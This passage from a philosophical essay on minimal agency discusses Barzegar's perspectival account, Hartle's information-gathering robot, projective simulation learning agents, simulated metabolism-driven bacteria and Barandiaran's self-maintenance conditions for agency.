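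On this account, an elementary particle cannot be an agent because it has no parts, but four electrons together could have a structure that lets them model their surroundings. Barzegar and colleagues therefore expect a threshold below which there is no agency and above which agency comes in degrees.

Barzegar and colleagues call their account perspectival because which side of the threshold a system falls on depends on how we describe it. An atom may be an agent if a physicist treats it as a nucleus with electrons around it, but not if she treats it as a single thing without parts, as she might when calculating the pressure of a gas. Similarly, an ant can be an agent in one context and the whole anthill in another. They say that our notion of a system always depends on theory, so there is no further fact about whether the atom is really simple or complex.

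Barzegar and colleagues, like Rovelli, hold that agency depends on how a system is described. Rovelli counts a system as an agent when the description omits the causes of its behaviour, but Barzegar and colleagues require the description to include the system's parts. As a description becomes more detailed, fewer systems tend to qualify as agents under Rovelli's view and more under theirs.

The atom doesn't require perspectivalism, however. The physicist who treats it as a single thing knows that it has a nucleus and electrons, and she leaves them out because she doesn't need them. We could say that a system is an agent if at least one correct description of it shows the necessary structure. Whether the atom qualifies would then not depend on what a particular physicist chose to ignore. Barzegar and colleagues don't consider this option, which would cause them little difficulty with the atom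 but would make the electron harder to deal with.

### What makes a model represent something

A pattern inside a system does not necessarily model anything outside it. Some philosophers of science hold that a model represents its target by resembling it or by having the same structure. Barzegar and colleagues object that these relations hold in both directions, while representation does not. A city resembles its map, for example, but does not represent it. Everything also resembles everything else in some respect. Other philosophers say that a model represents its target if it allows us to draw conclusions about it. But someone who only draws conclusions may just be checking whether propositions agree with one another, without relating them to the target.

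Barzegar and colleagues think action provides the missing connection between an agent's model and its surroundings. An agent builds the model from its interactions with its surroundings, then uses it in later interactions. The model represents the surroundings to the extent that it helps the agent in those interactions, and the surroundings do not represent the model in return.

This account looks circular because it explains agents in terms of models and then explains representation by what agents do. Barzegar and colleagues reply that they use agents only to explain how models represent, not to define what a model is. A data model is a set of elements and relations, which we can define without mentioning agents.

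The reply works for the word "model", but the definition of an agent needs more. It requires the system to model its surroundings, which Barzegar and colleagues say involves a minimal notion of representation. If an agent must represent its surroundings, and only an agent's actions can make a structure represent them, the definition is circular again. Requiring only a set of structured internal states avoids the circularity, but then nothing makes those states a model of the surroundings.

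We could remove the circularity with a small change, by saying that an internal structure represents a system's surroundings when earlier interaction with them produced it and it affects later interaction. Interaction doesn't require an agent. But under this definition, a representation can never be wrong. A map that leads a driver into a lake still affects where he goes. To call it a bad map, we need the idea that a model should help, and Barzegar and colleagues don't explain what would help a system that has no needs or goals.

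### The river and the electron

Such a weak notion of modelling also makes it hard to exclude the river. Rain running down a hillside cuts channels, which collect later rain into separate streams. The channels are deepest where most water has flowed, and the deepest ones carry most of the next storm's water. The minimal ingredients of agency that Barzegar and colleagues list are more than one degree of freedom, an internal structure for acquired information and "some correlation between previous information and successive evolution". The river seems to have all three, because the landscape has many interacting parts and earlier rain has given it a structure that affects what happens to later rain. Barzegar and colleagues could answer that the river doesn't use its channels as a squid uses its eyes, but they explain use as little more than this kind of influence.

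They say that elementary particles cannot be agents, but add in a footnote that a single electron could in principle be one if it categorised its surroundings using its position and spin. They later repeat the point in the main text, adding that the electron must also satisfy the rest of the definition.

The two claims rest on different requirements. An electron has no parts, as far as physicists know, but it has several degrees of freedom, since its position alone can vary in three independent directions. If an agent needs parts, an electron can't be one and the footnote is mistaken, but being elementary doesn't rule a particle out if an agent needs only degrees of freedom.

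The electron could also meet the other conditions in a weak sense. In principle, one magnetic field can turn its spin, and a second, uneven field can then push it in a direction that depends on the spin. The first encounter thus leaves a trace that affects the outcome of the second. It is doubtful whether this amounts to organising information, but Barzegar and colleagues provide no test that would rule it out.

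They consider two responses to the counterintuitive result that an electron counts as an agent: keep the definition and place the electron at the bottom of the scale, or raise the threshold. They see little need to raise it, because they think the definition already excludes many physical systems, and they ask what else one could require.

Barandiaran and colleagues define autonomy by the way the parts of a system sustain each other. Barzegar and colleagues consider this property and suggest a hierarchy of systems, autonomous systems and agents, in which the agents that meet their own definition are a subclass of those that meet the biological one. This would exclude an electron, which doesn't sustain itself by the activity of its parts. But it would also make their definition more demanding than the biological one, although they say in the same passage that theirs is more minimal.

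Perspectivalism is another way to make the two claims consistent. On this view, an electron might be an agent when treated as a combination of position and spin, but not when treated as a single thing. This weakens the threshold, though. Physicists can describe every known particle with more than one variable, so none falls below the threshold under every description, and the threshold separates descriptions rather than physical systems.

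A stronger condition would require an agent to keep a record of past interactions and use it to choose among possible responses. Neither the hillside nor the electron obviously does that. Designs by two physicists make the condition more precise.

### Hartle's robot

In *The Physics of 'Now'* (2005), Hartle describes a robot that gathers and uses information about its surroundings. He calls any such system an "information gathering and utilizing system", or IGUS, a term he coined with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

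The robot has a row of memory registers, P₀ to Pₙ. At regular intervals, it erases the image in the last register, moves every other image one place along and stores a new image in P₀. Suppose there are four registers and the robot faces a stack of cards whose top card changes from time to time. After it has stored images a, b, c and d in that order, the registers P₀ to P₃ contain d, c, b and a. At the next step, it erases a, shifts the rest and stores the next image, e, in P₀.

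Two processes use these images. Process U uses the registers to update a simplified model of the surroundings, which Hartle calls a schema. In the example, the schema might contain the rule that the cards appear in alphabetical order. Process C combines the schema with the image in P₀, predicts what will happen and decides what to do. If P₀ holds e, C predicts f. C never reads the older registers directly, so they influence behaviour only through the schema. Hartle calls C conscious and U unconscious, but points out that we could replace both words with the mechanical description, which makes the design properly naturalised.

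Hartle built the model to explain why people divide time into past, present and future although spacetime has no such division. The robot's present is whatever P₀ contains, and it lasts until the next image arrives. Hartle estimates that the present lasts about a tenth of a second for people. *An Experimental Information Gathering and Utilization Systems (IGUS) Robot* (2018) describes a robot meant to demonstrate the idea.

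Hartle notes that making a record often increases entropy but need not, whereas erasing one must. His robot erases an image at every step, so it has to process images in an order that agrees with the second law. Erasure is the only part of this process that must increase entropy, while Rovelli requires an increase for a choice.

Barzegar and colleagues regard an IGUS as a special case of their own agent. They say it uses only one model of the world, while their account allows a hierarchy of models and is therefore more scalable. The difference is smaller than this implies, because a schema can contain the paths of predators, rules such as "get food", rough laws of physics and summaries of events from long ago. Whether these make up one model or several depends largely on how we count. In the earlier *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, Hartle also describes a schema that includes the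 system itself, a feature that Barzegar and colleagues reserve for their third level.

One of Hartle's variations, the "No Schema" robot, feeds all its registers into C equally and decides from the raw images without a simplified model, so by Hartle's standard it acts without a schema. But its images are arranged in order of time, and an ordered set of images is already a data model in Barzegar and colleagues' sense. Whether the robot has a model therefore depends on how much structure we require a model to have. Hartle thinks evolution would be unlikely to produce such a robot, because it wastes computing power on old details. A frog trying to catch a fly needs the fly's present position and speed, not its location ten seconds ago. This is a reason to expect efficient agents to have models, but it doesn't prove that competent behaviour requires one.

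Hartle later applied the term IGUS very broadly. In *What are the Realities* (2021), he says that an IGUS acquires information about its surroundings, uses regularities in that information to create and update a schema, and acts on the schema's predictions. His examples are a self-driving car, an aeroplane on autopilot and a thermostat. The car fits the definition well. An ordinary thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, without extracting any regularity or updating a schema. It counts as an IGUS only if we accept implicit models. Barzegar and colleagues mention the biologist Howard Pattee's view that every controller that turns inputs into outputs defines an implicit model. On that view, requiring a model excludes hardly any controller.

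### Projective simulation

In *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011) describe an agent whose memory changes with experience. The memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of remembered perceptions and actions. Each new perception excites a matching clip, and the excitation then hops at random from clip to clip until it reaches one that triggers a real action. They call this process projective simulation because the agent can run through possible events in memory before it acts.

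The random walk follows simple rules. Each connection from a clip s to a clip a has a weight h(s, a), which starts at 1. The probability of hopping from s to a is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights leading out of s:

p(a | s) = h(s, a) / Σ h(s, a′), where the sum runs over every clip a′ that s leads to.

After each action, the weights change. A connection that the agent has just used gains the reward λ, which is zero if the action failed. All weights also drift back towards 1 at a rate γ between 0 and 1, which represents forgetting:

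new h = h − γ(h − 1) + λ for a connection just used, and new h = h − γ(h − 1) for any other.

Briegel and De las Cuevas illustrate this with a game in which an attacker tries to get through one of a row of doors. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow, and the defender, who doesn't know what arrows mean, steps left or right to block the next door. The defender's memory contains a clip for each arrow and a clip for each step. Suppose the attacker always shows a left arrow and then moves left, the defender happens to step left every time, and each success earns a reward of 1. The weight of the correct connection and the probability of stepping left then grow as follows.

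| Rewards so far | Weight, no forgetting | Probability of stepping left | Weight, γ = 0.1 | Probability of stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.71 | 0.79 |

Without forgetting, the probability approaches 1. With γ = 0.1, the weight can't rise above 11, because at that value each step's forgetting cancels the reward, so the probability stays below 11/12.

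Forgetting helps if the arrows change their meaning. Without forgetting, the defender has only a one in five chance of making the new correct move after three rewards for the old one, and failures don't lower the old weight. With γ = 0.1, every failure removes a tenth of the old weight's excess over 1. In simulations averaged over 1,000 defenders, Briegel and De las Cuevas reversed the arrows' meaning after 250 rounds. Defenders that forgot quickly adapted sooner but never blocked the attacker as reliably as those that forgot slowly.

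So far, the defender resembles an animal with a reflex that changes through training. Briegel and De las Cuevas say that an agent which "thinks for a while" must also be able to call up memories without acting on them at once. To allow this, they give each connection a tag that records whether it led to a reward the last time. If the walk reaches an action with a bad tag or none, the defender can hold back and start the walk again, up to a fixed total of R attempts. Once the correct step has a good tag, the defender takes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ, where p is the probability of taking it in a single attempt. After one reward, p is 2/3, so with two attempts the defender succeeds with probability 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9.

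This foresight is limited because the agent consults only a remembered reward. A richer version can also create clips. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) explains that the memory can change through new perceptions, changes in hopping probabilities and tags, and the combination and variation of existing clips. An agent can then run through sequences it has never experienced, which is the highest level on Barzegar and colleagues' scale.

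### Does the memory contain a model?

Barzegar and colleagues say that projective simulation corresponds to what they call modelling, and that both accounts define agency by action based on an internal model. But in *Projective simulation for classical learning agents* (2013), Mautner, Makmal, Briegel and colleagues say that the agent has no explicit model of its surroundings that predicts the next state or reward. They call the agent "model-free" in this sense, using a standard term from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning from rewards.

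The two statements refer to different kinds of model. The defender has a data model, because its memory sorts arrows into types and relates them to steps, but it has no predictive model, because its memory contains no information about where the attacker will appear if the defender steps left. It has only learned that stepping left after a left arrow tends to work. An agent can therefore satisfy Barzegar and colleagues' definition without making predictions, as Hartle's robot does, or evaluating alternatives, as Adlam and colleagues require.

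Later work adds predictions to the design. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2025) describe agents that use the accuracy of their predictions to interpret ambiguous observations. They tested the agents on a task that required well-timed responses and on navigating a partly observable grid. The agents resolved the ambiguity in both tasks and could work out how to reach any observation set as a target.

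Barzegar and colleagues also object that Briegel's notion of an agent relies on memory and experience, which they consider too rich for a minimal definition. But in projective simulation, Briegel's design, a memory is just a set of weights and an experience is just a change in them. The definitions differ because a projective simulation agent must be able to change its responses, while Barzegar and colleagues' minimal agent doesn't have to learn.

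### Locusts that learn to march

Ried, Müller and Briegel (2019), in *Modelling collective motion based on the principle of agency*, applied the design to young locusts. A few locusts marching together move in all directions, but denser groups line up and occasionally reverse all at once. Earlier models reproduced this by treating locusts as moving particles and assuming a rule for how each responds to its neighbours. Ried and colleagues wanted the rule to emerge from learning. For them, an agent must perceive and act, have an internal mechanism for choosing a response, and change its responses because of its own history, whereas a system that only follows preset rules is an automaton.

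The simulated locusts moved around a ring of 80 positions, one position at a time, and perceived neighbours up to five positions away. Each locust counted the neighbours moving in its direction, subtracted those moving the other way, and reduced the result to one of five values, from −2 to +2. It then either turned round or carried on, and earned a reward if it was moving with the majority of its neighbours. The weights on these choices all started at 1, so at first the locusts chose at random.

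The simulated locusts developed sensible responses within a few hundred steps. Groups of ten continued to move in a disordered way, groups of 40 aligned with occasional reversals, and groups of 70 kept the same direction for long periods. The locusts became more reliable at continuing with a majority than at turning to join one, because once most of them were aligned, they seldom met an opposing majority and so had less practice at turning. When Ried and colleagues switched off forgetting, the responses became almost deterministic, and even groups of ten stayed aligned for long periods.

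This shows that a very simple memory can acquire a rule that previous models had to assume. It shows less about real locusts, because the simulation rewarded agents for moving with the majority and so doesn't explain why alignment should benefit a locust. *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* (2020) goes further by letting the rules develop as agents adapt to different foraging environments. Ried and colleagues also point out that when real locusts change from solitary to swarming behaviour, they switch to rules that have already evolved. Their model matched the main features of a model fitted to experimental data, but it differed in how random fluctuations depended on the number of locusts, and they couldn't tell whether the difference was real or came from the choice of time units.

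Ried and colleagues' control experiment matters more for defining agency. In it, they simulated locusts with fixed weights that never learned, and these showed the same three patterns of movement as the learning locusts. Their definition counts the learning locusts as agents and the fixed ones as automata. Barzegar and colleagues' definition counts both as agents, because both sort what they perceive into five categories and use the result to choose a direction. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether agency requires learning, and observing the swarm can't resolve this because both kinds of locust move alike.

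### Chance and the source of an act

In *Projective Simulation in Action*, a 2025 book, Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller use the design to examine how agency, as a precondition of free will, fits into the physical world. They describe agents as persisting physical entities with active capacities. In *Agency as an emergent physical phenomenon* (2025), the abstract of a talk on their joint work, they start from the puzzle that scientists act on the world to learn about it, but the interactions they study contain no agency. They conclude that agency emerges in systems that have a body, learn and have a history, and that it is not fundamental.

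They also hold that indeterminism, which quantum mechanics supplies, is a key resource for agency. Projective simulation partly answers the objection that a random event is not a choice. Chance selects the path through memory, but the agent, unlike a coin or a lightning bolt, has learned the odds from its own past. The defender, for example, steps left four times out of five because it has been rewarded three times.

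It is less clear that the indeterminism must be genuine. A program could choose each hop using numbers that look random but come from a deterministic formula, and the defender would learn just as well. Genuine chance matters only if an agent must be able to act otherwise given exactly the same microscopic past. Rovelli requires only that the agent could act otherwise given the same large-scale past, and Barzegar and colleagues don't mention indeterminism among their physical requirements.

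The design does better with Davidson's climber, whose grip slipped because he wanted to let go. In projective simulation, an excited action clip need not lead to a real action, since the agent can hold back and start its walk again. We can therefore say that the thought of letting go arose in the climber without triggering an action, and that his nerves loosened his hand by another route. The slip was not an action because it didn't come through the part of the system that turns action clips into movement. Barzegar and colleagues' minimal definition can't distinguish the slip from a deliberate release, because an internal state influenced what happened next in both cases. But a programmer decided which clips count as actions in the artificial agent, whereas for an animal we would have to find the corresponding boundary in the nervous system.

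### The physical cost of learning

*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020), by the physicist Gerard Milburn and his co-authors, makes learning part of the definition of a causal agent. It describes a machine with sensors and actuators that stores correlations between its sensor readings and its own interventions, and so learns what it can bring about. The paper's example of learning is a perceptron, a simple network that sorts inputs by giving them adjustable weights. Feedback changes the weights until the machine classifies its training examples correctly. Milburn and his co-authors argue that this requires work and lowers the machine's entropy, because a machine that could have given many answers ends up giving the right one. Learning also narrows the behaviour of the projective simulation defender. Its choice between left and right carries one bit of uncertainty at the start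 and about 0.7 bits after three rewards without forgetting, although this is uncertainty about its behaviour and not the thermodynamic entropy of its hardware. The argument is compatible with Rovelli's claim that a choice increases entropy, because he counts the total for the agent and its surroundings. The learning machine can become more ordered as long as the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much. Milburn and his co-authors restrict the argument to classical machines and say that the thermodynamics of learning is at an early stage. If they are right, a causal agent needs a supply of free energy even before it makes its first informed choice.

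## Agents as systems that maintain themselves

A learning machine needs free energy, but it doesn't have to find its own. If its battery runs down, it stops until someone recharges it. A bacterium that goes without energy for long enough falls apart, and a new supply won't bring it back. Barandiaran and colleagues base their definition of agency on this difference. They define an agent as a system that sustains itself by its own activity and regulates its exchanges with its environment in ways that help it continue to exist. They argue that such a system meets three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and that a system lacking any of these isn't an agent.

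### Individuality

An agent must set itself apart from its environment without relying on an observer. The gas in a bottle fails this condition because only the bottle keeps it together. A binding force isn't enough to meet it. Gravity holds the planets near the Sun, but astronomers decide by convention what belongs to the solar system. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that artefacts get their identity from people, while living things have their own.

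The criterion applies to processes, not pieces of matter. Processes form an individual if each depends on at least one of the others, enables at least one of the others, and would run down without the rest. A plant's photosynthesis and leaf growth meet this criterion. Sunlight isn't part of the plant, because the Sun would shine without the plant.

The criterion works less well when the environment also depends on the organism. A beaver relies on its dam, and the dam would collapse without the beaver's repairs, so the criterion seems to make the dam part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether such features of the environment, or tools, belong to the agent.

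### Interactional asymmetry

An agent must also be the source of its activity. It is hard to say what this means physically, because when two systems interact, each affects the other. One approach is based on energy. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman describes an agent as a system that can act on its own behalf, and *Emergence Explained* reports his suggestion that the ability to perform a thermodynamic work cycle is fundamental to agency. A steam engine performs such a cycle. Its cylinder confines expanding steam so that the steam drives a piston, and the engine then returns to its starting state. A cell also channels energy into work, but unlike the engine, it uses some of that work to build the parts that do the channelling, such as its enzymes and membranes.

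Barandiaran and colleagues don't accept energy as a general test of agency, because a gliding bird gets nearly all its motion from the wind. They also doubt a statistical test, which would look for changes in the system that regularly precede and predict changes around it. Someone who dives off a cliff into the sea is acting and someone who falls off isn't, but gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so the measurements would hardly differ except for a split second at the edge.

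They propose instead that an agent modulates the interaction, which means that it changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S) during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both. Q stands for all the conditions on their interaction, and p for those the system can change. The asymmetry comes from the last equation, which has no counterpart for the environment. Before the dive, the diver interacts with solid rock. Her muscles change S, and this ends her contact with the rock, which is one of the conditions in p. She is then in free fall. The same movements in the middle of a field would have produced a hop, so the effect also depends on conditions she can't change.

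This requirement excludes a cell that takes in water by passive osmosis, even if the water benefits it, because the cell's organisation doesn't control the flow. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable. The asymmetry may therefore depend partly on a frame, meaning someone's choice of boundary, variables and standard for judging the system.

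### Normativity

A Parkinson's tremor comes from the patient's own body and changes how the body interacts with its surroundings, but the patient isn't acting. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must regulate its interactions by a standard that it can fail to meet. The standard can't come from an observer, because then a designer's opinion of a robot would help to make the robot an agent. In their account, the standard comes from the precariousness of systems that sustain themselves. A cell will disintegrate if certain reactions stop, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad, whatever anyone thinks of them.

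It is debatable whether this is a real norm. A cell will break down unless it pumps out salt, but it doesn't follow that the cell ought to pump. Jonas answers that a living thing has to keep doing something to exist, whereas a stone remains a stone without doing anything, so there is nothing for it to fail at. This explains how failure is possible, but not why survival should count as success rather than merely as one outcome among others. The detailed version of the definition avoids the word "norm" and requires only that the system's changes to an interaction help maintain some of the processes that constitute the system.

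Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
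| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism affects its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten may still be an agent when it crawls towards its mother. It fails to qualify as one only with respect to the warming, because the definition applies to each interaction separately.

Davidson's climber is harder to classify. He is holding another man on a rope, and his grip slips because the wish to let go unnerves him. The slip comes from his own body, changes his interaction with the other man and removes a danger to the climber's life. Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude it because they require an agent to modulate its interactions systematically and repeatedly, and a lucky slip isn't part of such a pattern. But a person may deliberately let go only once in their life, so Barandiaran and colleagues would need to explain what makes a single act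 part of a pattern.

### Closure of constraints

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio give a more specific account of how a system sustains itself. They define a constraint as a structure that channels a process while remaining practically unchanged by it. A cell membrane, for example, keeps enzymes and their raw materials together, which allows reactions that would hardly happen if the molecules drifted apart. The membrane barely changes in the fraction of a second that a reaction takes, but over longer periods its molecules decay and enzymes inside the cell make new ones. The membrane and the enzymes therefore depend on each other. When a whole network of constraints produces and maintains itself like this, Moreno and Mossio call it closure of constraints. Fulda explains in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that closure is the internal side of their account, while agency is the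 system's capacity to interact with its environment in ways that maintain its organisation.

Closure helps answer an objection to the 2009 definition. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) group that definition with accounts that equate agency with robust self-stabilisation, which they consider too permissive because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also show stable behaviour. The thermostat is a poor counterexample because a person sets its standard. The flame is a better one because its processes sustain each other: its heat vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces heat. It also draws in fresh air. But the flame makes neither the wick nor the wax that constrain how it burns, and it has no way to respond when either runs short. Requiring closure of constraints therefore excludes the flame more clearly than requiring mutually dependent processes does.

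Closure also excludes viruses. A virus particle outside a cell has no metabolism, and *Emergence Explained* notes that viruses don't consume energy. The particle lasts because its protein shell is chemically stable, and nothing in it repairs the shell. Inside a cell, the host's ribosomes and enzymes make new particles using the host's energy. The virus contributes instructions, but the host provides most of the constraints that direct the process. A virus can therefore have an enormous effect on its surroundings without being an agent. Many viruses eventually burst the cell that sustains them, so they would hardly count as self-maintaining even if the infected cell, rather than the particle, were considered the virus's active form.

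### A bacterium steered by its metabolism

Whether an ordinary bacterium qualifies depends on its biochemistry. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, alternates between "running" in a nearly straight line and "tumbling" into a random new direction. Receptors on its surface detect certain chemicals, and it tends to keep running while the concentration of an attractive one is rising. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. Biologists came to think that metabolism builds the steering machinery but doesn't influence it from moment to moment.

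Later experiments complicated this picture. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, blocking the metabolism of one attractant abolishes the attraction to that chemical and to no other. Researchers have found some dependence on metabolism in *E. coli* too. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, asked how far a bacterium could get with metabolism alone. (Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals.) Their simulated bacteria have no sensors, and each follows a short cycle:

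1. Material and an energy source enter the bacterium at rates that depend on their concentration at its present position.
2. A reaction turns them into a catalyst and waste. The catalyst speeds up the reaction that produces it, but it also decays.
3. The bacterium runs by default. Its chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of the catalyst.

A well-fed bacterium tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a starving one moves in a random walk. A simplified equation shows why the amount of catalyst differs between good places and bad ones. Suppose the catalyst forms at a rate krc and decays at a rate δc, where c is its concentration, r is the supply of resources, and k and δ are constants. Then dc/dt = (kr − δ)c, so the catalyst builds up where r is greater than δ/k and declines where r is smaller. In the full model, the build-up levels off as the reaction uses up the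 incoming resources.

Egbert and colleagues spread 100 simulated bacteria across a square, and the bacteria gathered where food was most concentrated. When the researchers also spread a second food evenly through the square, at half the peak concentration of the first, the gathering largely stopped because the bacteria could now feed almost anywhere. In another run, two corners held different foods, and halfway through the researchers added a chemical that stopped the bacteria from metabolizing one of them. The bacteria left that food's corner but kept gathering in the other, as *A. brasilense* does. They also moved away from a toxin that interfered with metabolism, although they had no means of detecting the toxin itself.

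The bacteria also responded to their own history. In one experiment, a food on the right of the square was useless without an ingredient found only in a strip on the left. Bacteria that happened to wander through the strip picked up the ingredient, and from then on the food attracted them. The last experiment had crossed gradients of two resources, plus a toxin. Over 50 trials, the bacteria settled where the combination suited their metabolism rather than where either resource was most abundant.

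These bacteria meet the 2009 conditions in a rudimentary way. The catalyst sustains the reaction that produces it, and without resources both disappear, which gives the bacterium a simple kind of individuality. By running or tumbling, the bacterium changes which chemicals reach it, so it modulates its interaction with the environment. The standard for judging its behavior comes from its metabolism. If the researchers reversed the rule so that the catalyst made the bacteria run, the bacteria would have the same needs but fail to meet them, because they would leave good food and stay in bad places.

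However, the programmers, not the simulated metabolism, supplied the membrane, the transport across it and the flagella (the rotating filaments that propel a real bacterium). Swimming uses nothing the metabolism produces, so a simulated bacterium whose metabolism had almost stopped would keep swimming. The model shows that a metabolism can steer behaviour, but not that it can produce the whole body.

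The reversed rule also shows a problem with the definition. Barandiaran and colleagues say that agents can fail, but they also require an agent's modulations to contribute to its maintenance. Taken literally, this requirement means that the reversed bacterium isn't an agent at all, and neither is *E. coli* when it swims towards a chemical it can't use. The definition needs to refer to what a system's regulation generally achieves, so that an agent can fail in particular acts.

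In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) compared simple behaviour that responds only to metabolism with simple behaviour that responds only to the surroundings, and found situations in which each failed to prolong survival. A simple switch between the two could integrate them. Sensors can presumably detect a danger before the bacterium's metabolism suffers, while a chemical's effect on metabolism can show whether it is helpful or harmful even if the bacterium has no sensor for it. In *Behavioral metabolution*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo argue that this immediate assessment of new chemicals can also affect evolution, because a change in metabolism may improve behaviour too.

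### Who supplies the constraint?

In a 2024 paper, Aguilera and Barandiaran presented "Thermina", a minimal model of an autonomous agent formulated in stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of energy and entropy in small fluctuating systems. Thermina continually produces entropy while it maintains itself. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that the model assumes what it ought to explain. An external "charger" and the system's geometry guarantee that some of the energy it dissipates does useful work, whereas a cell has to produce such arrangements itself.

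Hamidi and Deacon propose a hypothetical alternative called an autogen. It consists of molecules that catalyse one another's formation and yield a by-product that assembles into a container. Either process alone would use up its raw materials and stop, but together each limits the other. A container forms most readily where catalysis is fastest, and once it closes, it traps the catalysts and halts the reaction. If something breaks the container in the presence of raw materials, catalysis starts again and a new container forms. Hamidi and Deacon compare the autogen to a virus that needs no host, and they consider it a minimal agent by the 2009 conditions.

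Their objection to Thermina is reasonable if the aim is to explain where agents come from, but weaker if the aim is to study the thermodynamics of a self-maintaining system that already exists, since every model has to start from some assumptions. The autogen does produce its own constraint, but it is inert for much of its existence and needs outside damage to reopen it. It also regulates its exchanges less than even the simulated bacterium does. Hamidi and Deacon themselves say that such minimal agency is necessary for a theory of human agency but far from sufficient.

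### Maintaining oneself and looking ahead

López-Díaz and Gershenson think that self-maintenance alone falls short of agency, and they separate four ideas that other theories tend to run together:

- Autonomy is a system's capacity to regenerate the constraints that constitute it, while matter and energy pass through.
- Goal-directedness is a bias towards states that preserve the system's viability, its capacity to go on existing as the kind of system it is.
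- Agency begins when the system itself generates a kind of anticipation and uses it to modulate its interactions in the light of possible futures.
- Open-endedness is the capacity to reconstruct the variables, sensors, means of action and norms that define what viability will be.

A bacterium that started making the enzymes for a second sugar when it met a first, because the second usually follows, would be acting on something like a prediction. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria respond only to the present state of their metabolism. They are rudimentary agents by the 2009 conditions, but at most autonomous and goal-directed on López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory.

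The theory starts from diagrams, called (F, A)-systems, that represent how a cell fabricates and assembles its components. López-Díaz and Gershenson delete relations from the full diagram to obtain weaker kinds of organisation. Two diagrams that lack different relations may be impossible to rank against each other, so the kinds form only a partial order, and evolution need not have passed through them in a single sequence. They also add time to the diagrams. An enzyme acts within moments, decays more slowly and needs replacement on yet another timescale, so a snapshot of a cell can't show that it maintains itself.

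They argue that closure over several timescales already produces a primitive form of anticipation. A fully self-maintaining cell would then have some of what agency requires, which weakens the contrast between autonomy and agency. The remaining difference is how selectively a system uses its anticipation, and they propose a provisional set of measurable signs for this. Until experimenters apply these to real cells, it will be hard to tell whether this is a useful way to draw the boundary between autonomy and agency.

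### Agency or life?

The definition closely resembles a definition of life. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that life is sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions to survive. A dormant spore would presumably not be an agent until it revived. But they deny that life is necessary. Their definition refers to processes that depend on each other, and these could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits.

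Some patterns of behaviour in a simulated robot may qualify as agents, though the robot's body, which would survive without them, does not. The robot's sensors and motors interact with a medium that its activity reshapes, and certain patterns of behaviour maintain themselves there. Some of these can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. Ordinary robots don't qualify, because their designers decide what they are and what counts as doing well. Rovelli's chess program doesn't qualify either. It works through possible futures, but playing badly does not threaten its existence.

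The reply shows that a non-living system could in principle be an agent, but it also increases the number of things that might count as agents. Smoking sustains a craving and the craving sustains smoking, so a smoker's habit has something like its own conditions for survival, which may conflict with the smoker's. Barandiaran and colleagues allow different forms of autonomy to overlap in one body. Anyone who finds it absurd to call a habit an agent will want to restrict the definition to systems that also maintain a body, which brings the definition closer to requiring life.

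In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest that could exist, natural or synthetic. The question of the simplest possible agent is more radical, because it concerns what material organisation agency requires, not how life happens to achieve it. He nevertheless argues that we need to study how living things produced agents, even to build artificial ones.

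Fulda doubts for a different reason that the account explains agency. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle does, and an amoeba pursues its prey by entirely different mechanisms. In both cases we can explain the movement by the goal, since the predator would have moved differently if catching its prey had required it. Fulda argues that closure of constraints locates agency in the physical world but doesn't show why we need goals to explain what agents do. A complete description of the constraints might make talk of goals superfluous. Fulda therefore proposes identifying agents by their flexible pursuit of goals and using closure to explain how matter can produce that behaviour, a more modest task to which closure is better suited.

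### Measuring the agent's boundary

Barandiaran and colleagues want an agent to regulate its interactions as a whole rather than through a central controller. They admit they don't know how a system can respond to norms that arise from its whole organisation, or how to classify a reflex that is useful but works independently of the rest of the body. They also have no measure of agency.

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia propose a measure based on integrated information. They object that the 2009 definition first identifies an individual and then asks how it modulates its interactions, although in living things both seem to happen at once. Integrated information, written Φ, quantifies how far a system's causal constraints on itself exceed those of its parts. They apply the measure to a model with a sensor, a motor and an environment,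 each with two possible states. The environment influences the sensor, the sensor influences the motor, and the motor influences the environment. An extra connection runs from the motor back to the sensor.

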